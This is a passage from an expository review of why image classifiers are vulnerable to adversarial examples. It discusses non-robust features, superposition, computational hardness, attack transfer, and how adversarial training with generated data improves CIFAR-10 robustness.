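| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because every dog in that training set has the same wrong label. A network that had learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would give real dogs that wrong label too, and would score close to zero. Only the tiny perturbations in the training images matched the labels correctly, and these patterns carried over to ordinary photographs.

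In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost identically to both. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a network with substantial robustness on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the images, the resulting network had almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the images.

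But both data sets depend on trained networks, so the new networks could have inherited something other than natural patterns. To check whether the images merely encoded the original network's weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained other architectures on the data sets from the second experiment and got the same results. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set, but it accounts for only a small part of the accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the last row of the table, where visible information points to the wrong class.

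A more serious limitation is that not every adversarial example exploits a predictive pattern. Preetum Nakkiran showed this by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile patterns are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples.

A network also doesn't have to use these patterns to fit the data. Yang and colleagues showed that smooth, robust classifiers fit the standard image sets perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training returns a fragile one.

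### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as the cause. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active feature then slightly activates the others. This does little harm when only a few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising all 50 by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. Small changes add up in the same way in the linear explanation, but there they are changes to pixels rather than hidden features.

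They first trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed in more of them, which is called superposition, and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability dropped, however, when features were arranged in opposite directions along the same line. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so changing either property changed the other.

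Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a few active features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct, as one would expect if they had less superposition. But the experiment varied robustness rather than superposition itself, so it doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network fragile. Adversarial training could also simplify a network's activity in some way other than reducing superposition.

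Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) attribute adversarial vulnerability to training all layers together from a single error signal at the output (*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*). They instead train one layer at a time, using a loss with one term for classification and another that keeps the distance between images of different classes and the distance between images of the same class near a chosen ratio. On MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, their fully connected networks were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones and lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

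This is weak evidence about the cause. The main tests use only random noise and the one-step fast gradient method, which can miss adversarial examples when the gradient is uninformative. That could happen here because the neurons use tanh, which has almost no gradient when its input is large. Testing with stronger attacks would be an important check.

### A robust rule that is hard to find

A training sample may contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, but an algorithm may be unable to extract it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*. They prove that, for a broad set of tasks where a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to learn one if computing time is unlimited.

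The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of N candidate rules, at least one of which an attacker can never fool. We discard every rule that an attacker can fool on some training example. A rule that fails on more than 5% of attacked inputs survives n examples with probability less than e^(−0.05n), so the chance that any such rule survives is at most N · e^(−0.05n). For a list of 10^3,072 rules, about 142,000 examples reduce this chance to 1%, although no computer could check that many rules.

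Bubeck, Lee and colleagues then construct a task for which a robust classifier exists but there is no practical way to learn it. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in all directions except a hidden one, along which the two classes occupy separate bands. A rule that uses the hidden direction tolerates large perturbations. The classes also differ along a direction that a linear classifier finds quickly, but the difference is so small that an attacker can reverse it. Finding the hidden direction takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, a class that includes the usual forms of gradient descent.

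The result proves that a sample large enough for robustness in principle can still be useless for achieving it in practice. Because the task was designed to be hard, the result doesn't show that robust patterns in photographs are hidden in the same way.

### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool a network trained on one half of a dataset often fool a network trained on the other half. This is evidence against some explanations of adversarial examples and for others.

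Random initialization is the weakest explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks start with independent weights, an attack aligned with the weights of one works no better than random noise against the other. For a linear score on MNIST images, the attack is about 22 times weaker against the second network than against the first. Initialization may explain why networks start out fragile, but the weaknesses they share must come from something they have in common after training.

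Two samples can leave the same gaps, but that alone doesn't explain why the networks would give the same wrong answers there. Near-linearity can explain this agreement. If both networks approximate the same linear rule, which either half of the data is large enough to determine, their gradients point in similar directions.

The fragile-pattern explanation predicts transfer most directly, because separate samples of the same kind of image contain the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled set with fixed classes, which they had made using a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from that set were also more easily fooled, after normal training, by attacks designed for the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's results also fit this explanation, because he designed his adversarial examples not to transfer and networks couldn't learn from them. Computational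 hardness would lead to transfer only if efficient methods all rely on the same easy signal, as they would in the constructed task.

### Adding images

Researchers have tested the effect of more data most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The four results below use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes to each pixel limited to the common value of 8/255. All four combine extra images with adversarial training or a closely related method.

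Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10 from the collection it was drawn from, and used an ordinary classifier to label them. They also proved that, in the model with two normally distributed classes, unlabelled inputs can replace the extra labelled ones that robustness requires.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced collected photographs with images generated by a diffusion model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size and the number and quality of images, and used the resulting formulas to choose a more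 efficient combination.

| Year | Work | Extra images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 collected | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | hundreds of millions generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

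The networks also grew over these years, so the gains did not come from data alone. Two comparisons control for network size. A network of the size that Gowal and colleagues used had previously reached about 57% without extra images, nine points less than theirs. The first three groups all trained the same smaller design, a wide residual network with 28 layers, which reached 59.5% with the collected photographs, 63.4% with 100 million images from the older diffusion model and 67.3% with only 20 million from the newer one. The quality of the images therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the groups' training procedures also differed.

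Some later progress has needed no new data. In *MeanSparse*, Amini and colleagues (2024) raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network to 75.3% by suppressing small fluctuations in its internal activity after training.

Robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy. The network with 73.7% robust accuracy loses 20 percentage points under attack, and networks trained without regard to robustness classify about 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. According to the scaling formulas, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and data set become. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some attacks alter a small, blurry photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. A perfect score on this test may therefore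 not be a sensible goal.

### What the extra images contribute

Gowal et al. and Wang et al. trained their diffusion models on the same 50,000 photographs that the classifier already had, so the generated images contain no new observations. The generator interpolates between the photographs in a way that depends on its inductive bias. A gain of several points from a better generator, with the original sample unchanged, is therefore evidence more for the value of a good prior than for that of a larger sample.

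The new images are unlikely to help by literally filling the gaps between training images, because the distances are too large. Adversarial training protects a cube of half-width 0.031 around each training image, but a typical CIFAR-10 test image is about 0.48 from the nearest training image. If images varied in only eight dimensions, this distance would shrink like n^(−1/8) for n training images, and with 100 million images it would still be about 0.19. Reducing it to 0.031 would take about 1.7 × 10^14 images, and far more if the intrinsic dimension is higher. The networks must be robust on test images because they have learned patterns that extend well beyond the protected cubes.

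I think the improvement probably comes more from better estimation than from filling gaps in the input space. In the example with two normal distributions, a few more inputs helped without filling the space. More images could help adversarial training in a similar way, by making it easier to tell which of the patterns that survive an attack hold generally and which appear in the sample by chance.

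Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found signs of the problem that such data would address. As training continued, their networks' gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, especially for larger images. They suggest that a network tends to return to its initial steepness away from the training points. They also found that continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling raised test accuracy a little but severely damaged robustness.

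Extra data has improved robustness much less under ordinary training. Attacks succeeded against the ordinary networks described earlier that were trained on ten million YouTube images, on ImageNet and, for the ReLU network, on 50 million points from two spheres. These networks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but none of them is evidence that a larger sample is enough by itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a cleaner, small-scale comparison. They trained maxout networks on MNIST with extra points placed in different ways near the training images, then applied the fast gradient attack with changes of 0.25.

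| Extra training points | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Every pixel changed by +0.25 or −0.25 at random | 86.2% |
| Every pixel changed by a random amount up to 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Adversarial examples from the fast gradient method | 17.9% |

The random points hardly help, even though they lie at least as close to the images as the adversarial points do, because random changes seldom produce an error that training could correct. The figure of 17.9% would probably be much higher under a stronger attack, since the network trained against the same one-step method used to test it. Even so, the table shows that the location of additional points can matter far more than their number. Adversarial training uses the network itself to find useful locations, whereas a fixed sample of natural images is collected without reference to the network.

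### The objective or the optimizer

The remaining fragility may come from the training objective or from how well the training algorithm optimizes it. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the sample, so a network can meet the objective by relying on fragile but predictive patterns. If that is the cause, the remedy is to change the objective. The two-sphere experiments support blaming the algorithm instead. Every point in their data has one of only two lengths, a pattern a person could notice. After a million examples, gradient descent had still found only a flawed ellipsoid, although a perfect rule would have classified the sample at least as well.

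For image classifiers, we can partly separate the effects of the objective and the optimizer by changing only the objective. Adversarial training does this, and on CIFAR-10 it raises robust accuracy from zero to more than 40% without extra data. Most of an ordinary network's failure under attack is therefore not due to gradient descent being unable to find a more robust network.

The new objective also brings networks closer to human perception. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs and then searched for changes of Euclidean length up to 30 that would fool them. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a second often reported the same wrong category as the network, whereas random changes of the same length had no effect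 on their answers. When changes are this large, it is no longer clear that the network's answer is a mistake.

Changing the training objective does not eliminate all adversarial examples. Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that gradient descent can nearly meet the robust objective on the training images but fail to do so on new ones. Even with hundreds of millions of generated images, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues still fails on 26% of attacked test images. If about 10 of those percentage points come from images whose labels no longer fit after the attack, the remaining 16 or so are due to the data, the network and the optimizer.
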